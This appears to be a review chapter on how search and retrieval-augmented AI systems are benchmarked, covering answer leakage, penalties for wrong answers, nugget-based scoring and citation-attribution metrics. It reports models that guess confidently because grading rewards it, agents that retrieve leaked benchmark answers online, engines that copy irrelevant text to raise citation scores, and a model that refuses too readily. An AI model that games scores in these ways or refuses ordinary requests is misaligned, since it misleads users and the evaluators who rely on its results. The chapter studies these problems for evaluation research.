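In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), people who had to search for at least two hours before giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. In the same study, eleven models with search tools averaged between 51.4% and 77.3% over four attempts at each question. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 scored highest, at 77.3%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 72.1%.

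### Saturated and leaked questions

Critics of this approach point out that fixed questions become too easy as models improve. Natural Questions and TriviaQA no longer separate leading models, which is why OpenAI built SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, so it tests a model's memory but is a poor test of retrieval. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, from its main index because models had saturated it. Defenders reply that harder questions are available, such as those in BrowseComp.

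Hard questions do not stay hard either, because models learn more. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions with no tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. With tools, it solved 73.0% by the same count. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes much of the score without tools to broad general knowledge, beyond any leak of the questions. A test without tools cannot separate the two explanations, but in both cases the benchmark counts answers the model already knew as successful searches.

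The paper's remedy is a set of 335 questions that each depend on a fact published within the previous 90 days. No model answered more than 2% of them from memory. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's.

The order of the models changed less than their scores. In the published results, 10 of the 55 pairs of models change order between the two tests, a tau of 0.64. Half of those changes involve DeepSeek v3.2, which came last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. BrowseComp overstated how well agents search, but it still ranked most of them sensibly. The new questions will also test search less well once their facts enter training data, so someone has to keep writing more.

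Agents that search the web can find a benchmark's answers online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On MedMCQA, their main test agent retrieved a page with both the question and its answer for about a quarter of the questions. It answered 97.5% of those correctly, excluding cases where it also found pages with only the question. They estimated that such leaks raised scores across the benchmarks by up to 4%. The effect is small partly because the agent already answered most MedMCQA questions correctly.

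Something similar has happened with BrowseComp. *Glasseek* (2026) describes an agent that found a public GitHub page reporting that a gold answer misspelled "Tobias Smollett" as "Tobias Smollet". The agent recognised the question as its own, but the judge still marked its final answer as incorrect.

Benchmark makers have responded by hiding or filtering their questions. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) dropped 77 of its 500 candidate questions after models without internet access answered them, and publishes the rest in encoded form with a separate key. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps half of its 2,104 questions on remembered facts private. Artificial Analysis now gives more weight to private test sets. However, outsiders cannot audit a private set the way Haas and colleagues audited SimpleQA. They could find its duplicates and wrong answers because OpenAI had published the questions.

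### Short facts and the questions people ask

Another objection is that few people want to know when a Colombian municipality was founded, and nobody phrases a question as a chain of clues, as BrowseComp does. *The FACTS Leaderboard* partly addresses this by choosing questions that reflect widespread user interest and confirming that Wikipedia contains the answers. But it also keeps only questions that were hard for a group of open models, and the answers are still people, dates and places.

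The length of the answer is a bigger obstacle. Someone asking how to toilet-train a toddler needs several pieces of advice and some idea of which apply, and no single string can represent all of that. Supporters can fairly say that a model that gets isolated facts wrong will probably get them wrong in a long answer too. But a model that knows every fact may still choose the wrong ones, leave out an important one or cite a page that does not support its claims. Wei and colleagues presented SimpleQA as a measure of one part of factual accuracy, and it is most useful when read that way.

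### Scoring a decision not to answer

The "not attempted" grade allows a benchmark to distinguish a wrong answer from an honest "I don't know". Whether the distinction affects a system's score depends on the points attached to each grade. Suppose a right answer scores 1, silence scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. A system that has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − c(1 − p)

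by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With c = 1 the system should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 9 only if it is more than 90% sure.

Two hypothetical systems each receive 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and leaves 35 unanswered.

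| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Confidence needed to answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 1/6 | 14% | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 25 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −35 |

A scores higher than B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a sixth of a point. On the 35 extra questions it answered, A got 5 right and 30 wrong, a success rate of 14%. If A is the same model as B with an instruction never to decline, these extra answers are guesses that most readers would not want, yet plain accuracy ranks A higher. If the penalty c were 9, a system that answered nothing would score higher than both.

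*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Developers train models to do well on benchmarks that, like exams with no marks for a blank, reward guessing. The paper proves that if a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team reviewed used this kind of grading. The argument also holds with retrieval, because a guess still has a better expected score than declining when search finds nothing convincing.

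They propose stating the penalty in the question itself. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a threshold t, and would state that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is the formula above solved for c. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model can adjust to a stated threshold, while a hidden penalty favors whichever model's level of caution happens to match it. They want this rule in the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside the many others that reward guessing.

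The proof concerns the best way to earn points. The further claim that optimizing for such points makes released models guess is plausible, but it is supported only by argument, since the paper does not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

Some benchmarks already penalise errors. CRAG, a 2024 benchmark for RAG systems, gives 1 for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. Under this scoring, if an answer would be either perfect or wrong, a system should answer only when the chance of a perfect answer is above 50%.

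SimpleQA's headline number is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It penalises wrong answers only mildly. With R right answers, W wrong ones and N unanswered,

F = 2R / (2R + 2W + N)

Answering one more question instead of declining it, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the numerator of F on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F whenever p is greater than F/2. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that a guess with better than even odds always raises the score. The threshold is lower for weaker models, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right.

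The choice of rule changes how real models rank. The first three number columns below are Haas and colleagues' results on SimpleQA Verified, and the last two apply the penalties to those results.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Not attempted (%) | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
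| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 2.9 | −29.7 |

Opus 4 ranks last on accuracy, third with c = 1 and first with c = 3. Ranking these models therefore requires deciding how much harm a wrong answer does, which differs between a pub quiz and a question about a drug dose. Nobody told the models about a penalty, so the last column does not show how they would behave if they knew of one.

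Newer models differ even more in their willingness to guess. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In the example above, A's rate is 100% and B's is 22%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although only one model had higher accuracy on the same test. Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, and the company's newest model still guesses often more than a year after they described the problem.

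The rate has to be read together with accuracy. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 10 has a rate of 60%. One that gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60 has a rate of 20%, but gives twice as many wrong answers.

Counting refusals misses the doubt that models express in words, though they express little of it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time, so a reader who trusted only unhedged answers would still often be misled.

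A retrieval-augmented system must also judge whether the passages contain enough evidence to answer, which SimpleQA does not test. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, tested this with questions about invented companies and products, which no model could know from training. They wrote 54 questions with supporting documents, then reused them without the documents, so that the correct response was to refuse. A system that refuses too readily, as GPT-3.5 did in the 2023 study of instruction-following models, would do well without the documents and badly with them. The benchmark also covers contradictory documents and passages cut off in the middle, but with only three questions for each, too few to compare systems.

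Even with such a test, the right response can depend on what the system is for. *LiveBrowseComp* includes an experiment in which agents could search a collection that lacked every document supporting the answer. Six models solved an average of 6.2% of the questions under this condition, compared with 26.1% without search. The paper treats the drop as a failure because the agents lost answers they could give from memory. But some agents may have declined to answer because they found no evidence, which is the correct behavior for a RAG system instructed to answer only from its sources. The scores count only correct answers, so they do not show how many of the lost answers became refusals and how many became errors.

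## The case for scoring the content an answer covers

For questions that need several pieces of advice, such as the one about toilet-training a toddler, TREC's RAG track replaces the gold answer with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. A grader marks each fact as present or absent, however the answer words it, and the score is the share of facts present.

The idea comes from TREC's 2003 question-answering track, which included "definition questions", open-ended questions about who or what something is. Ellen Voorhees of NIST defined an "information nugget" as a fact that an assessor, the person who judges systems' output for TREC, could mark as present or absent in a response. The assessor listed the nuggets, marked as vital those a good response had to include, and then checked every system's response against the list.

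This took a lot of labour, and researchers tried to automate it in 2005 and 2006, well before large language models. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used a language model for both steps. Their system, AutoNuggetizer, scored answers in the first RAG track in 2024. They chose to update an old method rather than invent a new one because two decades of research on nuggets still applies to the parts the language model does not change.

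### How AutoNuggetizer works

The 2024 track used 301 questions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing search engine, such as "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". The organisers chose questions that call for several facts from several documents. Some participants searched the track's passage collection themselves, and others worked from 100 passages that the organisers supplied. Answers could be at most 400 words long. AutoNuggetizer scores them in five steps, and OpenAI's GPT-4o makes the judgements in steps 2, 3 and 5.

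1. Select passages. The system keeps every passage that a judge has graded as at least "related" to the question. The judge is either a NIST assessor or UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade passages.
2. Build the list. GPT-4o reads the passages ten at a time. Each prompt contains the question, ten passages and the list so far, which starts empty. The model returns an updated list of at most 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each, without repetition and with the most important first.
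3. Label the nuggets. The model marks each one as vital, if a good answer must contain it, or okay, if it is worthwhile but not essential.
4. Cut the list to the 20 most important nuggets. This mostly removes okay nuggets.
5. Match. For each answer, the model reads the question, the answer and up to ten nuggets at a time, and labels each nugget as support, partial support or no support.

In these labels, "support" means only that the answer contains the nugget. Whether a cited source backs the statement is a separate matter. The two main scores for an answer are

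vital strict = vital nuggets labelled support / all vital nuggets

all strict = nuggets labelled support / all nuggets

"Strict" means partial support earns nothing. The track's main score is vital strict, averaged over all questions for each run. An earlier report, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024), also defines versions that give half a point for partial support or count an okay nugget as half a vital one.

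### One answer scored against two lists

One question was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". GPT-4o answered that rulers captured people inland and sold them to European traders on the coast for gold, guns and other goods, and that the trade depended on their involvement. The 2025 paper prints five sample nuggets from a fully automatic list, with GPT-4o's verdicts, and five from a list that a NIST assessor edited, with the assessor's verdicts.

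| List | Nugget about African rulers | Importance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Support |
| Automatic | Waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No support |
| Automatic | Exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial support |
| Automatic | Were crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Support |
| Automatic | Increased internal slavery through the trade | Okay | Partial support |
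| Edited | Sold slaves to European traders | Vital | Support |
| Edited | Sold war captives to European traders | Okay | No support |
| Edited | Sold criminals to European traders | Okay | No support |
| Edited | Sold debtors to European traders | Okay | No support |
| Edited | Had a lasting negative impact on Africa | Okay | No support |

On the automatic sample, the answer contains two of the five nuggets, both among the four vital ones, so its vital strict score is 2/4 = 0.5 and its all strict score is 2/5 = 0.4. On the edited sample, it contains one of the five nuggets, the only vital one, so the scores are 1/1 = 1 and 1/5 = 0.2.

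The 2024 report prints the complete lists, and scoring against them reverses the order of the vital scores. Against the 15 automatic nuggets, the answer scores 4/9 = 0.44 on vital strict and 6/15 = 0.4 on all strict, which a developer would call middling. Against the 18 edited nuggets, it scores 1/6 = 0.17 on vital strict and 5/18 = 0.28 on all strict, which is close to failing.

This gap comes from several small decisions. The exchange of slaves for firearms is labeled vital on the automatic list but only okay on the edited one. An automatic list drawn from passages that assessors had graded has one nugget about selling "war captives, criminals, and debtors", while the edited list has three, so an answer that omits this detail loses three times as many all strict points on the edited list. Both complete lists include, in the same words, the vital nugget that rulers transported captives to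 coastal slave forts. GPT-4o found it in the answer, but the assessor did not. Either verdict is defensible, because the answer describes taking captives to the coast but never mentions forts.

### How closely automatic scores follow the assessors

To test AutoNuggetizer, NIST assessors scored 45 runs by hand on 56 questions. For 36 questions, they started from 30 nuggets that AutoNuggetizer had drafted, without importance labels, and added, removed or merged items while consulting the relevant documents. This took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list from scratch, as in 2003, which took about two and a half hours per question. The assessor who made each list then checked every answer to that question against it, without seeing any model's verdicts.

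The fully automatic scores ranked the runs much as the assessors did. Kendall's tau for the vital strict score was 0.887 against the edited lists, so about 6% of pairs of runs were in the opposite order, and 0.727 against the lists written from scratch, or about 14% of pairs. Having fewer questions explains part of the difference, since tau for the edited lists fell to 0.826 when the team used only 20 of those questions. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that some of the rest arises because assessors who start from a model's list may end up with one that resembles it. In the example above, nearly every item on the edited list copies, rewords or splits a nugget that GPT-4o had produced from the same passages. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how well the method reproduces independent human judgement, although it rests on only 20 questions.

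Agreement was much lower on individual questions. When the team ranked the runs separately for each question and averaged the results, tau was between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the score and the kind of list, and between 23% and 32% of pairs were in the opposite order.

Both results can hold because random errors shrink when scores are averaged over many questions. Suppose that the choice of nuggets and the matching errors typically move an answer's score by 0.2 in either direction, at random. The typical error in a run's average over n questions is then 0.2/√n, which is 0.033 for 36 questions and 0.045 for 20. A gap of 0.1 between two systems would usually still show in those averages, but on a single question the error is twice as large as the gap. AutoNuggetizer can therefore help a developer decide which of two systems is better overall, but it is a poor guide to why one answer failed,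 and Pradeep and colleagues themselves call it inadequate for debugging individual answers. More questions would not help if the model consistently preferred one system's style, because averaging reduces only random errors.

Agreement improves when people decide what belongs on the list and the model only does the matching. With the assessors' edited lists and GPT-4o as the matcher, the average tau for single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662 on vital strict, and the share of reversed pairs fell from about 26% to 17%. This division of labour also saves the most time. A list takes one to two and a half hours to make but can be reused for every later system. Matching by hand adds work with each new system, and 45 runs on 56 questions already produced 2,520 answers. GPT-4o scored all 146 runs on all 301 questions, nearly 44,000 answers.

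The scores are less dependable than the rankings. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. On the 36 edited lists, it found 27% of the nuggets fully present, compared with the assessors' 36%, and it used "partial support" almost three times as often. In 2025 the track used GPT-4.1 for matching, and GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the assessors. It gave all 20 runs that assessors scored by hand higher vital strict scores on the same nuggets, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.25. A score of 0.4 from a model is therefore not equivalent to 0.4 from an assessor, and changing the model can reverse the direction of the error.

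### Long requests and their parts

The 2025 track replaced short queries with 105 "narratives", requests of several sentences that a language model wrote from clusters of related queries. One asks how sport affects society, naming athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and then how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of sports. A system could get credit for many nuggets on athletes' pay while ignoring the rest of that request.

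Upadhyay and colleagues therefore added a second score. Two OpenAI models split each narrative into at most ten sub-narratives, which people then reviewed and corrected. The sports narrative has nine, including "Athlete compensation issues" and "Inclusion in sports". An assessor or a model links each nugget to a sub-narrative, and an answer covers a sub-narrative if it fully contains at least one nugget linked to it.

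In the published example, five nuggets belong to four sub-narratives. One answer fully contains a vital nugget about unequal pay and an okay nugget about sports fostering community identity. It partly contains two other vital nuggets, on national pride and business interests, and lacks an okay nugget about how leagues make their money. The vital strict score is 1/3 because the answer fully contains only one of the three vital nuggets. Sub-narrative coverage is 2/4 because the answer covers compensation and societal impact but not culture or business.

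The best of the 20 runs scored by hand got 0.39 on vital strict and 0.70 on sub-narrative coverage, so its answers addressed most parts of a request but left out most of the vital facts. Coverage is more lenient because a single fact about pay, for example, is enough to cover pay. It is most useful for detecting parts of a request that an answer ignores.

The team compared three degrees of automation with fully manual scoring on 22 narratives. They reported that the vital strict scores were furthest from the assessors' when models did everything, closer when assessors graded the passages, and closest when assessors also edited the nuggets and a model only matched them. The published averages of the 20 runs suggest that the assessors' work did little to improve the ranking of systems. Leaving out ties, the fully automatic scores reversed 15 of 182 pairs of runs (a tau of 0.84), and automatic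 matching of edited nuggets reversed 14 of 185 (a tau of 0.85). As in 2024, human effort seems to improve the scores for single questions more than the ranking of systems. For sub-narrative coverage, by contrast, rankings changed little with the source of the nuggets but agreed less with the assessors' rankings when a model did the matching.

### Reports and question-and-answer nuggets

Another TREC track, RAGTIME, asks for longer reports and uses a different kind of nugget. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that write English reports from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request has a background section about the person asking. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition wants a report on how the Inca built Machu Picchu and what its structures were for. Eleven problem statements each came with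 two backgrounds, because the facts worth including depend on the reader.

RAGTIME follows ARGUE, a framework that Mayfield and colleagues published in 2024 for evaluating reports. A grader makes yes-or-no judgements about a report's sentences, citations and facts. ARGUE uses nuggets, each of which is a question with one or more acceptable answers. The judgements produce two scores, the share of nuggets for which the report gives an acceptable answer and the share of sentences that their citations support.

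In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the height of the Statue of Liberty to explain the advantage of questions over statements. One document may give the height as 305 feet and another as 93 metres. If a list of statements included both, the same fact would count twice. A question about the height is one nugget with two acceptable answers. Whoever makes the list can also require a report to give all the answers, as for a question about the members of a group, or accept any one of them, as RAGTIME did.

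The track is harder than AutoNuggetizer's because a nugget counts only if each document cited for the sentence fully supports it. Assessors wrote an average of 16 nuggets per request, and the best system covered about 23% of them, or fewer than four. The automatic version, Auto-ARGUE, runs on Meta's Llama 3 70B and gave much higher scores. It gave one of the organisers' runs a coverage of 0.498, compared with 0.227 from the assessors. Tau between the automatic and human rankings was 0.549 for coverage, so the two rankings ordered about 23% of pairs of runs differently. The human scores also include judgments by GPT-5 Mini, which judged 7,961 of the 25,032 pairs of sentence and citation because an error in distributing the work kept them from the assessors.

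Li and colleagues automated the writing of the nuggets too. Their pipeline summarises each relevant document, writes question-and-answer pairs from the summary, merges questions that mean the same and keeps 20. When Auto-ARGUE scored reports with these automatic nuggets and with human-written ones, the two rankings had a tau of 0.734. Compared with the ranking from fully manual scoring, the automatic nuggets gave a tau of 0.505 and the human-written nuggets 0.578. Most of the disagreement with manual scoring therefore came from the automatic judgements of the reports, and the automatic nuggets added a little. One possible reason for the disagreement is that RAGTIME requires correct judgements of both the nugget and the citation, so errors in the two accumulate.

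### Rubrics for research reports

Deep-research agents, which search for a long time and then write a report, often face tasks where a list of facts is not enough. An investment analyst wants the right figure, a sound calculation and a conclusion that the evidence supports. A rubric can include a criterion for each of these and give it a weight. The score is

score = points for the criteria that the report meets / all available points

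With one point for each vital nugget and no other criteria, this is the vital strict score.

Experts usually write rubrics by hand, one question at a time. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) list three finance benchmarks built this way. They point out that new company filings can change the correct figures, so experts have to repeat their work to move a benchmark to a later date. The team, led from the finance AI company LinqAlpha, had experts write general guidance once and had models write the rubrics. One model researches each expected value from sources up to a fixed date, and a model from another company reopens the sources to check it. Code then checks that the points add up to 100 and that more than half go to what the question asks for.

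A report's score depends heavily on the rubric's weights. For example, one question asks for two debt ratios of the shopping company QVC. The draft rubric gave 25 points to each ratio and 25 to the twelve-month figure in their denominator. The reviewing model raised each ratio to 30 and cut the denominator to 15. A report that got only the two ratios right would go from 50 points to 60, and one that got only the denominator right would drop from 25 to 15.

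Lee and colleagues scored the same responses from eight models with the experts' rubrics and with the generated ones. On BigFinanceBench, one of the three benchmarks, the two scores for a response differed by 19 points on average. Tau between the two rankings of responses to the same question was 0.62, so nearly one pair in five was reversed, ignoring ties. The generated rubrics included 61% of the experts' criteria with the same expected value on BigFinanceBench, 41% on FrontierFinance and 81% on Finance Agent Benchmark. As with nuggets, two reasonable lists for the same question can give the same response quite different scores.

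The comparison with other automatic methods also shows that a criterion needs to include the expected value. Otherwise, an answer with the wrong debt ratio can meet a criterion such as "states the debt ratio". A method called Qworld included more of the experts' criteria than FinAutoRubric if one ignores the expected values, but it agreed least with the experts' rankings on all three benchmarks.

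Checking an answer against precise criteria is easier than writing them. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open-weight model and human annotators gave the same verdict on 89.3% of 664 criteria, with a kappa of 0.76. Those criteria applied to a model's reasoning during training, which is more uniform than the text of research reports, so agreement on reports may be lower.

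### Deciding what belongs on the list

Most of the uncertainty in these methods comes from the choice of facts. Li and colleagues consider wide variation on single topics unsurprising, because people and models disagree about which information is central. Keeping the facts that most documents mention does not work well. When the team picked 20 nuggets from the same pool in three ways, the most frequently mentioned ones gave a tau of 0.541 with the ranking from human-written nuggets, and a random selection gave 0.591. Only a classifier trained on examples of human-written nuggets did clearly better, with 0.734. It uses 19 properties, including how well a question fits the background of the person asking.

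Models also label a larger share of nuggets "vital" than human assessors do. For the 20 questions in the 2024 track with nugget lists written from scratch, assessors labelled 59% of their nuggets vital, while GPT-4o labelled 70% of its own vital. The label matters because the main score counts only vital nuggets.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that people should choose the facts before they see any suggestions from a model. Someone who reviews a model's suggestions under time pressure tends to approve them, so the review looks like human judgement but provides little check. Pradeep and colleagues had earlier reported that their assessors spent an hour on each list, which suggests careful work. Both can be right, since an assessor may edit a draft carefully and still not think of a fact missing from it.

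Dietz proposes a tool in which an expert reads answers from unnamed systems, highlights what matters and writes short notes. In her example, an expert notes a "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity", and a model turns this into a nugget, a full question about demand for avocados and crime in Mexico. The tool then shows which answers would match the nugget, so that the expert can reword it if it is too specific to match any answer or so general that it matches every good system and cannot distinguish them. The tool is a prototype, and the paper reports no experiment comparing its lists of nuggets with those that people make by editing a draft.

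### Length, errors and citations

A score based on recall rises with every relevant fact and never falls, so longer answers have an advantage. RAGTIME set limits of 2,000 and 10,000 characters for the same requests. Under the higher limit, Auto-ARGUE's coverage score rose from 0.365 to 0.604 for one run and from 0.478 to 0.644 for another. The organisers' run, whose reports averaged about 1,300 characters under both limits, stayed at 0.498. The ranking also changed (tau was 0.583 between the short and long versions), though some of the change may be noise in the automatic scoring.

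In the 2024 track, vital strict scores generally rose with the number of words, but scores varied widely among answers of the same length. Pradeep and colleagues propose comparing each system with the best score that any system achieved at its length. A word limit also partly controls for length, but it rewards packing in facts, which may not be what a reader wants. Neither method establishes how long an answer should be.

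Recall also has no penalty for false statements. GPT-4o's answer about the triangular trade credits both rulers and merchants with opening new routes around people who would not cooperate. According to a passage retrieved for this question, only merchants opened the routes, and they did so to avoid rulers. Neither complete list has a nugget about trade routes, so the mistake doesn't lower the answer's recall. Dietz's tool allows "avoid" nuggets, which lower an answer's score if it contains specified wrong or off-topic content. These help with errors that someone has anticipated, such as a common misconception, but nobody can list every false statement in advance.

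AutoNuggetizer's nugget recall also doesn't account for citations, which the TREC tracks assess separately. A run can rank high on one score and low on the other. Of the 20 runs that assessors scored by hand in 2025, the one with the lowest vital strict score, 0.06, had the highest score for citations that support their sentences, 0.84. The run with the highest vital strict score, 0.39, scored only 0.36 for its citations.

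## The case for checking every claim against its source

Counting nuggets measures how much an answer covers, but it does not help a reader decide whether to believe a particular sentence. Some researchers argue that people cannot rely on an answer they cannot check, so an evaluation should score each statement together with its citation. An uncited answer may be entirely true, but a reader has to repeat the search to find out.

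### The "according to" test

The usual standard comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if the system identifies a source and an ordinary reader would accept the statement with "according to this source" in front of it.

In the paper's example, a user asks a chatbot for George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". Annotators can't check that sentence on its own, so they first work out from the conversation that it means Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. They then check this claim against the source, a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). The statement passes even though the reader has to subtract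 one date from the other.

Rashkin and colleagues at Google deliberately left the quality of the source and the truth of the statement out of the test.

### The 2023 audit of generative search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied this test to four commercial products. They sent each one 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and hired 34 crowdworkers to read the answers and the cited pages. They defined two scores:

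citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that make a claim about the world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. For example, in the sentence "Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol", citing one page for each benefit is enough.

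| Search engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Crowdworkers rated YouChat's answers the most useful, although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine.

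Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness. They suggest that engines gain precision by copying from web pages, even when the text does not fit the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. The correlation is based on only four averages, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. The audit provides stronger evidence that an answer can seem helpful while half of its sentences lack full support.

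### Splitting an answer into facts

Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences because a single claim has no clear linguistic definition. Scoring whole sentences misses differences in support within a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

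FActScore therefore breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. A language model makes the split and people correct it. Other people then look up each fact in the English Wikipedia. The score for a response is

FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the response

Checking each claim against its source reveals small errors. For example, a biography by Perplexity named a baseball player the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia lists the award as Pitcher of the Week. A system's score is the average score of its responses, excluding questions it declined to answer.

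Across biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, the only one with search, scored 71.5%. Perplexity lost more points for facts unrelated to the person (14.8%) than for relevant facts that Wikipedia did not support (11.1%), because it often copied irrelevant search results.

The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. They are reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but Min and colleagues say the method does not apply to open-ended or debatable subjects. Many of the TREC questions are about such subjects.

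FActScore also ignores the system's own citations, because it checks every fact against Wikipedia. Min and colleagues counted the citations separately and found that Perplexity included them for 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those it did not, so the presence of a citation did not indicate accuracy. Some of the cited pages may still have supported the sentences that cited them.

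### Citation scores from an entailment model

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated citation checking in a benchmark called ALCE. It uses an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether the cited passage or passages imply the sentence from the answer.

- A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. Otherwise its recall is 0.
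- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the sentence and the other passages still do without it.

Suppose that a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together entail it. If passage 2 alone does not entail the sentence, but passages 4 and 5 together do, then passage 2 is irrelevant. If the sentence needs both 4 and 5, two of its three citations are precise.

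Gao and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ones and found a kappa of 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Agreement was lower for precision partly because the entailment model cannot recognise partial support. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a 2025 survey, found that nine studies had reused ALCE and that only one other benchmark of this kind had been used more than once.

Gao and colleagues found that a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first retrieved passage as its answer and citing it. Their benchmark, ALCE, catches this only because it also scores fluency and correctness.

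### The TREC support scores

In TREC's RAG track, an assessor reads one sentence of an answer and the passage it cites, then gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

weighted precision = total points / number of citations judged

weighted recall = total points / number of sentences in the answer

The track's example is an answer with three sentences. The first cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. The first sentence earns 0.5 points and the second earns 1, for a total of 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5. ALCE and the 2023 audit give no credit for the first sentence, so under their rules the answer would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.33.

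A gap between precision and recall means that the system left sentences uncited. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 0.65 but a recall of 0.40 for the GPT-4o baseline. The Command R+ baseline had similar precision (0.64) but higher recall (0.58). This matches the two answers about toilet training, in which GPT-4o left most of its sentences without a source.

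Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but in both 2024 and 2025 assessors judged only the first citation, because NIST could not afford to check them all. A sentence therefore scores zero if its first citation fails, even if its second would have supported it, and 19 useless citations after a good one do not lower its score. Thakur and colleagues present weighted precision as a penalty for citing too much, but it cannot penalize extra citations when only one per sentence counts. If every sentence has a citation, weighted precision equals weighted recall.

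### Human and automatic verdicts on the same citations

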